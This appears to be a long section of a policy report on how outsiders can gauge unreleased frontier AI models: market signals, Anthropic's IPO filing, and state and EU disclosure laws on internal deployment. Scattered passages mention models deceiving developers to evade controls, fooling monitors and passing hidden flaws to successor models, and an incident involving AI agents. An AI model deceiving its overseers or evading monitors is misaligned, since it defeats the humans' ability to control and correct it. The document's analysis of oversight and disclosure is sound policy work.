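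A register of clusters would have helped the government count and locate chips, which outsiders already do reasonably well, but it would have helped much less in identifying who was using them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies identify their largest AI customers and report them to the government, much as banks report suspicious transfers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a version limited to foreign customers of American cloud companies, but it hadn't finalised that either when Biden left office.

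The European Union has gone further. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 operations. Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in half a day, even at 11% utilisation. A separate EU energy law makes operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power report their energy use, but the public sees only national and EU-wide totals.

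A more useful report would give each developer's total computation for the quarter, on its own and rented chips, divided between training, research and customers. That would remove most of the uncertainty about how heavily the chips are used and who uses them. A sudden shift of computation from customers to research would be a warning that a developer was using its best models mainly for itself. Regulators could check the totals against electricity bills and cloud companies' records, but they would still need test results to learn how good the models were.

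## What markets and investor filings reveal: lithium in 1954 and Anthropic in 2026

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out the secret fuel of the hydrogen bomb. He worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He and his colleagues knew that the government was developing the bomb but not which metal it needed. The engineers wouldn't tell them, so Alchian listed the candidates (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium), looked up which companies produced them, and asked a broker for their share prices. Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply while the others had hardly moved. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within two days RAND told him to withdraw it. On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a bomb fuelled with lithium deuteride, a solid compound that made hydrogen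 bombs light enough for aircraft to carry.

Share prices, interest rates and the documents that companies write for investors might reveal something about hidden AI models in the same way.

### What the lithium price showed

The memo is lost, and Alchian described it only decades later. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, rebuilt the study from prices printed in the *Wall Street Journal*, and they don't match Alchian's memory. He recalled a rise from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. In print, the shares fell to $3.50 in mid-September, ended the year at $5.125, and reached $13 only in late March 1954, three weeks after the test. But lithium did stand out from the other candidates, both before and after the test:

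| Share or index | Change, 31 December 1953 to 26 February 1954 | Change, 26 February to 30 December 1954 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corp. | +73% | +224% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corp. | +10% | +49% | +64% |
| American Smelting (thallium) | +2% | +57% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | −12% | +84% | +62% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +5% | +36% | +43% |

On 28 January 1954, before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named its three American producers, so anyone who bought the shares in February might have read about it there. The better evidence for Alchian's method is from late 1953, when he remembered following the prices.

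Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, examined that period with an event study, the standard way of testing whether a share moved unusually. The researcher estimates how the share would normally have moved and subtracts this from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return can be the share's average in an earlier period, or a prediction from how the whole market moved. Adding the abnormal returns over n weeks gives a cumulative abnormal return, CAR. The test statistic is

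t = CAR / (σ√n)

where σ is the typical size of the share's unexplained weekly movements. A value of t beyond about 2 in either direction would occur by chance roughly one time in 20. For Lithium Corp., σ was around 4.5%, so over 15 weeks the share had to beat its expected return by about a third to pass.

Lithium Corp. passed the test from mid-November to mid-December when the baseline was January to July 1953. If the baseline ends a month earlier, the weekly result is significant only at the looser 10% level. If the expected return allows for movements in the Dow, only one week passes. With most of 1954 added to the baseline, lithium's returns look ordinary until the end of March. Some buyers may also have known about the company's profits without knowing anything about a bomb. On 30 November it reported earnings of 26 cents a share for nine months, up from 3 cents a year before. Alchian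 was right about lithium, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the story suggests.

### Why lithium was an easy case

Lithium Corp. was a publicly traded supplier with one main product and sales of only $2.3 million in 1953, so a weapons programme could transform its business. Its sales reached $12.2 million by 1956. Newhard left DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse out of his comparison because they were too large and diversified for their share prices to react much.

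The input was also specific. Alchian already knew that a bomb was coming and had a short list of four metals, so he only needed the prices to identify which one it used. He couldn't have learned from them how powerful the bomb was, which even its designers misjudged, expecting about 6 megatons and getting 15.

Finally, some people knew the answer and could buy shares. Newhard considers the price rise before the test consistent with inside information. The main American restrictions on insider trading came later.

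### Suppliers' shares in 2026

AI developers have publicly traded suppliers such as Nvidia, but Nvidia sells to nearly all of them, so a jump in its share price can't show which developer has made progress. Chips are also far less specific to one use than lithium, since the same chips can train a secret model or answer customers' questions.

Companies that rent out AI data centres are closer to Lithium Corp., because most of their business depends on AI. Shares in three of them, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell by more than 30% in October 2026 as investors worried about debt and the cost of expansion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). That same month, METR was finishing the assessment that found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their old pace, so anyone using these shares to gauge AI capability would have got the direction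 wrong. The falls are also consistent with a more hopeful reading from Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor quoted in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), that the market was moving on from "investment in compute at any cost" to valuing results.

Alchian's informed buyers are mostly missing too. Thousands of people at AI companies know something about unreleased models, but the law now forbids them to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. Suppliers can still invest openly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its public offering. They know a lot about Anthropic's orders, but most of them also earn money from those orders, so the purchase is poor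 evidence of what they think of its models.

### What Anthropic's own price says

A developer's own valuation avoids the problem of shared suppliers. In September 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion. Outsiders could see the increase in its shareholders' accounts. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that Amazon booked a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake for that quarter. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it might still have to issue, roughly eight times its valuation 14 months earlier.

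Over nearly the same period, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold, from about $1.4 billion to $17 billion. Investors paid about 33 times annual revenue (at the latest quarter's rate) at the start and about 22 times at the end. Sales of released models are therefore enough to explain the whole increase in valuation. Investors may also have allowed for a hidden model, but the price doesn't show it.

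The first day of trading suggests how much mood affects Anthropic's share price. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The 13% fall reduced the company's market value by about $260 billion, but opinions of Claude's abilities can hardly have changed so much in a few hours.

The buyers also lacked at least one relevant fact. By Alpöge's timeline, he and Claude found the Riemann proof three days before Anthropic set its share price, and he announced it only after trading began. An event study of that announcement might show what investors thought a mathematical breakthrough was worth, but a single day's movement in a newly listed share would be hard to interpret because there would be almost no price history for estimating a normal return.

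If word got out that a developer had trained a far better model, its shares could rise because investors expected the developer to sell the model's work. They could fall if investors expected the government to restrict the model, as it did with Mythos 5 in June. They might not move at all if the developer had no plans to sell that work. The share price reflects demand, regulation and the general mood about AI as well as capability, and outsiders have no reliable way to separate out the effect of capability.

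Traders in prediction markets can bet on a narrower question. A contract might pay $1 if a named event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Before Anthropic's listing, people used such markets to bet on its value, and thezvi reports that traders lowered their valuation by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. Prediction markets work best for questions that outsiders will soon be able to answer anyway. A contract on which company will top a public ranking is easy to settle, but a contract on an unreleased model's score can't be settled unless the developer publishes the score.

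### Interest rates as a signal

In early 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at the bond market instead. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that either multiplies economic growth or kills everyone, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates. A simplified version is

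real interest rate ≈ ρ + θg + h

Here ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and h is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings useless. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, g is 2% and h is zero, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%, and an expected 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so the authors concluded that bond markets weren't expecting transformative AI of either kind in the next few decades. The argument is attractive because an outsider doesn't need to know whether AI will go well or who will build it.

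One reply is that a few well-informed investors may not have enough money to move so large a market. They would also have to wait years to be proved right, and those who bet on extinction could not spend their winnings if it happened. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that the bet pays earlier, as soon as other investors change their minds. Another reply is that more saving could push rates down, either because people fear losing their jobs to AI or because the gains from AI might go mainly to rich people who save most of their income.

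Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi ran something like Alchian's test on this theory in 2025. They found that long-term US bond yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Under the simple theory, better news about AI should have raised them. The result doesn't refute the theory, because the releases may have disappointed investors or eased their fears of disaster, but it makes rates harder to interpret.

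Interest rates were rising in the autumn of 2026. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026) mentions this as a difficulty for companies that need to finance data centres. Inflation and government borrowing raise rates, and so does heavy borrowing to build data centres, whether or not the builders are right about AI. So even if the theory is correct, the rise may not mean that investors had come to expect faster growth.

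At best, this method measures what bond investors believe, and they are outsiders too. It can't show which developer is ahead, because there is one interest rate for everybody.

### Adding up Anthropic's commitments

An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially on 1 June 2026, published a 335-page version on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Unlike a share price, an S-1 contains figures the company has to defend in court if they are wrong.

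The number that attracted the most attention was how much Anthropic had promised to spend on computing. Its October filing left the total blank, so journalists calculated their own, and because they counted different things, their totals ranged from about $450 billion to $807 billion. The lowest, from a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, covers cloud-computing agreements. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026) reports a Reuters count from the confidential draft. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) cites a count by Fortune, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up every deal in the October filing that had a dollar amount.

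| Count | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| KSL, from the draft | $518 billion | Six partners, including $84.5 billion of cancellable deals |
| UA.News, from the October filing | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements and $125–150 billion of reserved capacity |
| Tom's Hardware, from the October filing | $782–807 billion | All priced deals, whether fixed, capped or estimated |
| Anthropic, in the November amendment | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases |

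Six companies' figures add up to the $518 billion: Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion), Broadcom ($161.2 billion), xAI ($84.5 billion) and AMD ($20 billion). Without xAI and AMD, the total is $413.7 billion, or 80%, which matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. By late October, the deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI's parent had grown, and Anthropic had listed other deals.

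The November figure settles the question because it is Anthropic's own total and the latest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that this $895.4 billion excludes an expected $125–150 billion for Google's chips and more than $20 billion for AMD's, because those deals have no fixed dollar commitment. Including them brings the total to somewhat over $1 trillion. Not all of the $895.4 billion is easy to trace in the filing. The deals in it with known prices add up to roughly $640 billion, so at least $250 billion is for something else. About half of that could be the $125.2 billion of five-year leases that UA.News describes, for data centres that outside companies will build and run for Anthropic.

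Most of this money is due in later years. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that some of the obligations run for almost two decades. About $70 billion is due within 12 months. Anthropic spent around $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, an annual rate of $40 billion, so its spending is set to rise by at least three-quarters. The company gave no figures for the power its chips use or for how its capacity is split between types of chip, so outsiders can convert the dollars into computation only by returning to estimates from buildings and cooling equipment.

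The commitments do show that Anthropic expects enormous demand. A company might expect that because it has seen a remarkable internal model or because its revenue has grown twelvefold in a year.

### Research computing and customers' computing

Before the S-1, an outsider would have had to estimate from totals how Anthropic divided its computing between customers and research. In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure. If running Claude for customers cost 40 to 60% of revenue, that would have been $1.8 to 2.8 billion, leaving about $4.5 to 5.5 billion for training and research. This calculation looks sensible, and the filing lets outsiders check the method.

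The table uses the figures that Tom's Hardware took from the S-1, in billions of dollars. The rows for free access and for training and research are the outlet's estimates, and the last row applies the 40 to 60% assumption.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
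| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Training, research and internal use, if serving margins were 40–60% | 1.6–1.9 | Below zero to 2.4 |

The assumption fails in both years. In early 2025 Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after serving costs, so the method overestimates research computing. A year later it kept 85%, and the method's estimate is less than half the true amount, or even negative. An outsider with perfect figures for revenue and total computing could have concluded that Anthropic had almost stopped doing research, when research made up at least 66% of its computing bill. The filing's own split is better than anything outsiders had before.

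It has limits, though. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and doesn't explain how it divides their cost between uses, so the split depends on an accounting rule that readers can't see. More importantly for the hidden gap, research and development includes training runs, experiments and internal use of Claude. Spending on these together rose about fivefold in a year. Investors can't tell how much of the increase paid for AI agents doing research, which would be very useful to know because METR found that faster growth in training computation had not caused Anthropic's acceleration.

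In the third quarter, customer demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity, and it bought $5 billion of extra computing at short notice, for considerably more than it usually pays. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that this was a main cause of the quarter's $567 million operating loss. Anthropic could presumably have moved some chips over from research instead. Paying extra suggests it was reluctant to take chips away from research, although some of them may have been unsuitable.

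Revenue alone would have been a misleading guide to Anthropic's capability that summer. Its revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which thezvi attributes partly to customers' dislike of some recent Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. During the same months, Anthropic finished training at least two of the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate of its pace.

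### AI-written code and unreleased models

Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The company had about 5,300 employees, and its revenue per employee had risen from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million in a year. Both figures are hard to use as measures of capability. If Claude's share of the code rose from 90% to 95%, the share written by people would halve, but the company wouldn't necessarily work twice as fast. Revenue per employee mostly reflects sales.

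Anthropic's filing discloses more about its plans for AI research than about its results. According to thezvi, the company's core business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warns that this approach could let a model pass its flaws on to later models in ways that are hard to detect, and could produce new models too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

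These warnings are weak evidence about any particular model, though they are striking to see in a prospectus. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. A warning protects the company from lawsuits whether or not the risk is imminent. A company with a dangerous internal model would therefore write much the same warning as a company without one, which makes the likelihood ratio only slightly above 1.

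For unreleased models, the S-1 seems to give investors such warnings instead of measurements. Investors could learn more from METR's report, which came out two weeks before the shares began trading, but it didn't show how good those models were or what they might earn.

The amended filing also omitted October's revenue and the amount of revenue that came from distillation, in which other developers train their models on Claude's answers. The distillation figure matters for concentration because a rival that pays to distil Claude adds to Anthropic's sales while catching up with it.

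### How securities law forces and discourages disclosure

A company that sells shares in the United States must disclose material facts on the subjects that the SEC's rules cover. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its size. If an internal model has a 10% chance of adding $200 billion to a company's value, the expected gain is $20 billion. That would be material for most companies, but it is only about 1.3% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. A very large developer can therefore regard even an impressive model as immaterial.

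Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it had to include. The company has hardly any defence, even if the mistake was innocent. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability if they investigated properly. Someone who paid $83 for a share and still held it at $60 when the lawsuit began could claim up to $23, less any part of the fall that the company could show had another cause. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so it had a strong reason to report its computing costs accurately.

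The same liability makes a company careful about good news. Buyers sue when shares fall, and they have no claim if a secret model performs very well and the shares rise. Boasting about an unreleased model is risky because it may disappoint, and the legal protection that listed companies have for honest forecasts doesn't cover a first sale of shares. But if a model that the company knew to be dangerous later caused an expensive accident, shareholders would ask what the company knew on 18 November, and their lawyers would examine the staff warnings published on 24 November. Section 11 therefore pushes companies to reveal hidden dangers more than hidden strengths, although a general warning may be enough to satisfy it.

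The quiet period is a separate legal restriction on what a company can say outside the official documents once it starts preparing to sell shares. It is meant to stop the company from talking up the price. Under this restriction, Anthropic announced on 1 June only that it had submitted a draft, that the sale would depend on market conditions, and that it hadn't yet decided the number of shares or their price. Companies usually stay cautious for 25 days after trading begins, which for Anthropic means until mid-December.

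The quiet period gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer silence, but the restriction is on promoting shares. Companies can still publish the kind of factual information they normally give customers, including benchmark scores. Anthropic released system cards throughout the autumn and let METR publish its estimate in the middle of the process. OpenAI, which had also submitted a confidential draft in June, published its perplexity chart in November.

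Listed companies can also withhold information, because American law has no general rule that a company must reveal every important fact as soon as it learns it. A developer can usually say nothing about a new model until a scheduled report requires it, provided that it doesn't mislead anyone and its insiders don't trade in the meantime. These rules protect ordinary investors, but they also keep the most relevant information out of the share price.

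### Later filings and OpenAI

Anthropic will now have to publish accounts every quarter, and its annual report for 2026 is due early in 2027. If it keeps the same categories, outsiders can see whether research and internal use are taking a growing share of its computing. A sharp rise in that share while sales were flat would be a reason to ask what the company was doing with its best models. Other shareholders have little power to demand more than the law requires, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes.

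OpenAI hasn't made its S-1 public and is aiming to list in 2027. The public knows its 2025 figures only because the writer Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts, which the Financial Times then verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft.

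A public filing from OpenAI would help most with measuring concentration. Company accounts show who pays to use the chips, so outsiders could then compare two of the leading developers. The comparison would be rough because the two companies pay different prices for computing and, with no common rule to follow, may separate research from serving customers differently. Google and Meta would still be harder to compare because their accounts mix AI research with much larger businesses.

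## Disclosure laws and internal use: California, New York and the European Union

A few recent laws require developers to explain the risks of their models. Three of them, in California, New York and the European Union, at least partly cover models that only the developer's staff use. The United States has no federal equivalent. CNA said in September 2026 that no broad American law requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that haven't yet caused concrete harm.

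### What California's SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic and OpenAI both far exceed that threshold.

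A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, which means letting a third party use, modify, copy or combine it with other software. Giving the model to staff, or to a third party mainly for testing, doesn't count. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos looks like deployment under this definition. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it didn't have to publish a report unless outside partners were already using the model.

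The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The report doesn't have to include general capability scores or the date when staff began using the model, so the public can't work out the release lag from it, even after release.

Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model could be far ahead of its rivals at AI research and barely appear in a catastrophic risk assessment, unless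 its developer connected that skill with one of these dangers.

SB 53 has two requirements on internal use, and both apply only to large developers. The first is to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, protect unreleased weights, and review the risks before deploying a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally". They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

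Second, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

A three-month reporting interval is long compared with known release lags, such as the six weeks or more for Mythos Preview. If a developer sends its summaries every 13 weeks, a six-week period of internal use has a 46% chance (6/13) of including a reporting date. More often than not, the public would hear of such a model before the state received a summary that could mention it.

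Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely denied having a stronger internal model would seem to break this rule only if the denial misled people about catastrophic risk.

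The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic brought in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes.

### New York and the European Union compared

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

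New York's officials have somewhat more power than California's. Developers need their agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, and the officials can make rules requiring further reports or publication. They can also share the summaries on internal use with other government bodies, whereas California's provision on sharing mentions only incident reports and reports from staff.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of all general-purpose models and stricter ones for providers of models with "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties, and the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models,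 restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be $138 million.

Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper compare all three laws in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and the table follows their reading of the EU rules on internal use.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
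| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who has duties on internal use | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | The same, if the model has some link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, if the Act covers the model |
| Trigger for publishing details of a model | Making it available to a third party | The same | Placing it on the market |
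| Reports on internal use | Confidential risk summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | The same, but officials must agree to another schedule | General safety framework; detailed Model Report once the model is on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents throughout the model's life |
| Redaction | Allowed in published documents, with reasons | The same | Model Reports go to regulators |
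| Registration | None | Developers, every two years | Developers notify the Commission of models above 10^25 operations |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### A model that nobody outside ever uses

Suppose a Californian developer with billions in revenue from older models finishes training its strongest model in January 2027. Its researchers start using it on 1 February to design its successor, and nobody else ever gets access.

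Under SB 53, the public could read the company's framework, which describes its general approach to internal use, but would learn nothing about this particular model. By about the end of April, the Office of Emergency Services should receive a summary of any risk assessment the company had made. The summary doesn't have to include test scores or even name the model, so officials might learn only that the company had considered the risks of its internal systems and found them acceptable.

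New York would get a similar summary if the company developed or ran the model partly in the state, for instance because researchers in a Manhattan office used it. If the company kept the model in California, New York's duties wouldn't apply to the model. New York also publishes a list of registered large developers, but they register only their ownership and contact details, not their models.

In the EU, disclosure depends on whether the Act covers the model. If it does, the Commission should receive the company's safety framework, reports of any serious incidents and notice that the model exists, and it could ask for more. Otherwise, the Commission would have no right to any of this.

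California would require less of a developer that has never sold anything. Without revenue or a large affiliate, it wouldn't count as a "large" developer, so the state wouldn't require a framework or summaries from it. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties don't apply to companies of its size. The revenue test spares small firms paperwork, but it also exempts the kind of company that keeps all its work in-house. New York's original computing test might have covered such a company.

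### Does the EU Act cover models that are never sold?

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that unreleased models may well fall under the Act and that companies can't assume otherwise. She takes up the question because of the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI says an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

Drawing on *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Kwon and Casper explain how the EU's AI Act could cover models used only inside their developers. The Act applies to AI systems that are put into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". But it mentions general-purpose models, as distinct from the systems built on them, only in connection with placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system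 and puts that system into service. Using a model in-house nearly always means connecting it to tools, code and other infrastructure, so most internal models would qualify.

One weakness is that a recital guides the interpretation of an EU law but can't create a duty by itself. Another is that the Act excludes research, testing and development that come before a model goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper reply that this exclusion covers only work done before any deployment, even internal deployment. The Act also exempts systems that serve only scientific research, but they don't think this covers speeding up the development of commercial products. The developer in the example could still argue that its model was unfinished and that using it was part of developing it. Kwon and Casper accept that a model that helps build its successor is both a working tool and part of ongoing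 research.

Geography may be a bigger obstacle, because the argument concerns systems that a company puts into service within the EU. On this reading, a company whose European staff use the model every day would be hard to exempt, but one that runs it only in California for researchers there has a much better case for exemption.

If Recital 97 does apply, the consequences could be larger than Kwon and Casper suggest. They write that for internal systems regulators would mainly see the general safety framework, because the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report would presumably be due too, as would the public summary of training content that the Act requires. That summary would reveal the model's existence to everyone. Developers therefore have good reason to resist this reading.

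### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm on the catastrophic scale described above; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. RAISE uses the same list. Both laws require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

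The July break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and no account puts the damage close to $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents' conduct met the test for deception. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable in Europe but that future ones may not be. One of the models involved was already on sale, but an incident involving only an unreleased model would raise the question of whether the Act applies at all.

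Incident reports also do little to reveal capability, because a sudden improvement doesn't count as an incident. California's reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use, but the public will see only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to keep those totals vague to avoid identifying anyone.

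### Three gaps in regulation

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into three gaps. The first is uncertainty about scope, as with the EU Act. In the American state laws, the uncertainty comes from the word "extensively", which neither statute defines and which could refer to how many staff use a model, how long they have used it or how much they rely on it. A federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a related problem. It would let officials request code, training data and weights from any developer of advanced AI, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

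The second gap is that the rules require checks at fixed times, while internal models can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on its own code and connecting it to other models. By March the model could be much more capable, even if no single change seemed large enough to the company to report. Under the EU Code, a provider should reassess a model when it gets more tools or more computing power to run on, but the provider judges whether the change undermines its earlier safety case. At the rate of progress seen in public models, capability rises by about 3.5 ECI points between quarterly reports, more than four times the August gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

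The third gap is information, because even a regulator with strong powers to demand documents has to know which company to ask and about which model. In the EU, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risk from a particular model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, but the panel would first have to know the model exists. In other dangerous industries, American regulators get information without waiting for tips. Nuclear inspectors work inside power plants, and drug companies submit trial plans before they begin testing.

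Kwon and Casper suggest tying legal duties to what a model does, such as doing work the company depends on or accessing sensitive systems. This matches the risk well, but officials would have to trust the company's description. A threshold based on the total computing used to run an unreleased model would be easier to check, though it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They also discuss continuous logs that inspectors could audit, which would handle daily changes better but cost more and require expert staff.

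### What developers could disclose

The laws largely let developers decide what to report about internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what to include. They count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for work such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the developer also sells it. This definition avoids having to decide when internal use becomes "extensive".

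They want developers to explain how internal models relate to released ones and to report scores on public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Developers would also disclose any large jump in capability in areas such as hacking, and what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to the unreleased ones, averaged over the previous month.

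Questions about use include how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The remaining questions cover safeguards and governance, such as whether the company has tested models' ability to fool its monitors, which uses it forbids, and roughly how many employees have access.

Outsiders could estimate the hidden gap directly from internal and released models' scores on the same benchmarks, provided the benchmarks were hard enough. On a benchmark with the difficulty and slope of WeirdML, a model at 173 on Epoch's index should score 90% and a model at 180 should score 94%. Those seven index points represent six months of progress, but a reader could easily dismiss a difference of four percentage points in the scores. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen benchmarks may be nearing saturation for the best models.

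They also discuss the risks of disclosure. Describing how models are related could reveal a new training run long before the model's release, and details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. If a company revealed that it had moved a lot of computing to internal use, its rivals might move theirs too. Admitting that human oversight is weak could embarrass a company or attract regulators.

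They generally propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. A company could tell regulators about a new model family first and the public after a short delay. It would update benchmark scores at each major internal change or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They accept that none of this fully removes the embarrassment, but argue that a company benefits from discovering a dangerous practice before it causes an accident.

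### Enforcement so far

The EU's first known step came in late August 2026, when the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. By 11 October it was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission hadn't named the companies, and a request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That suggests a broad reading, but doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that is never sold.

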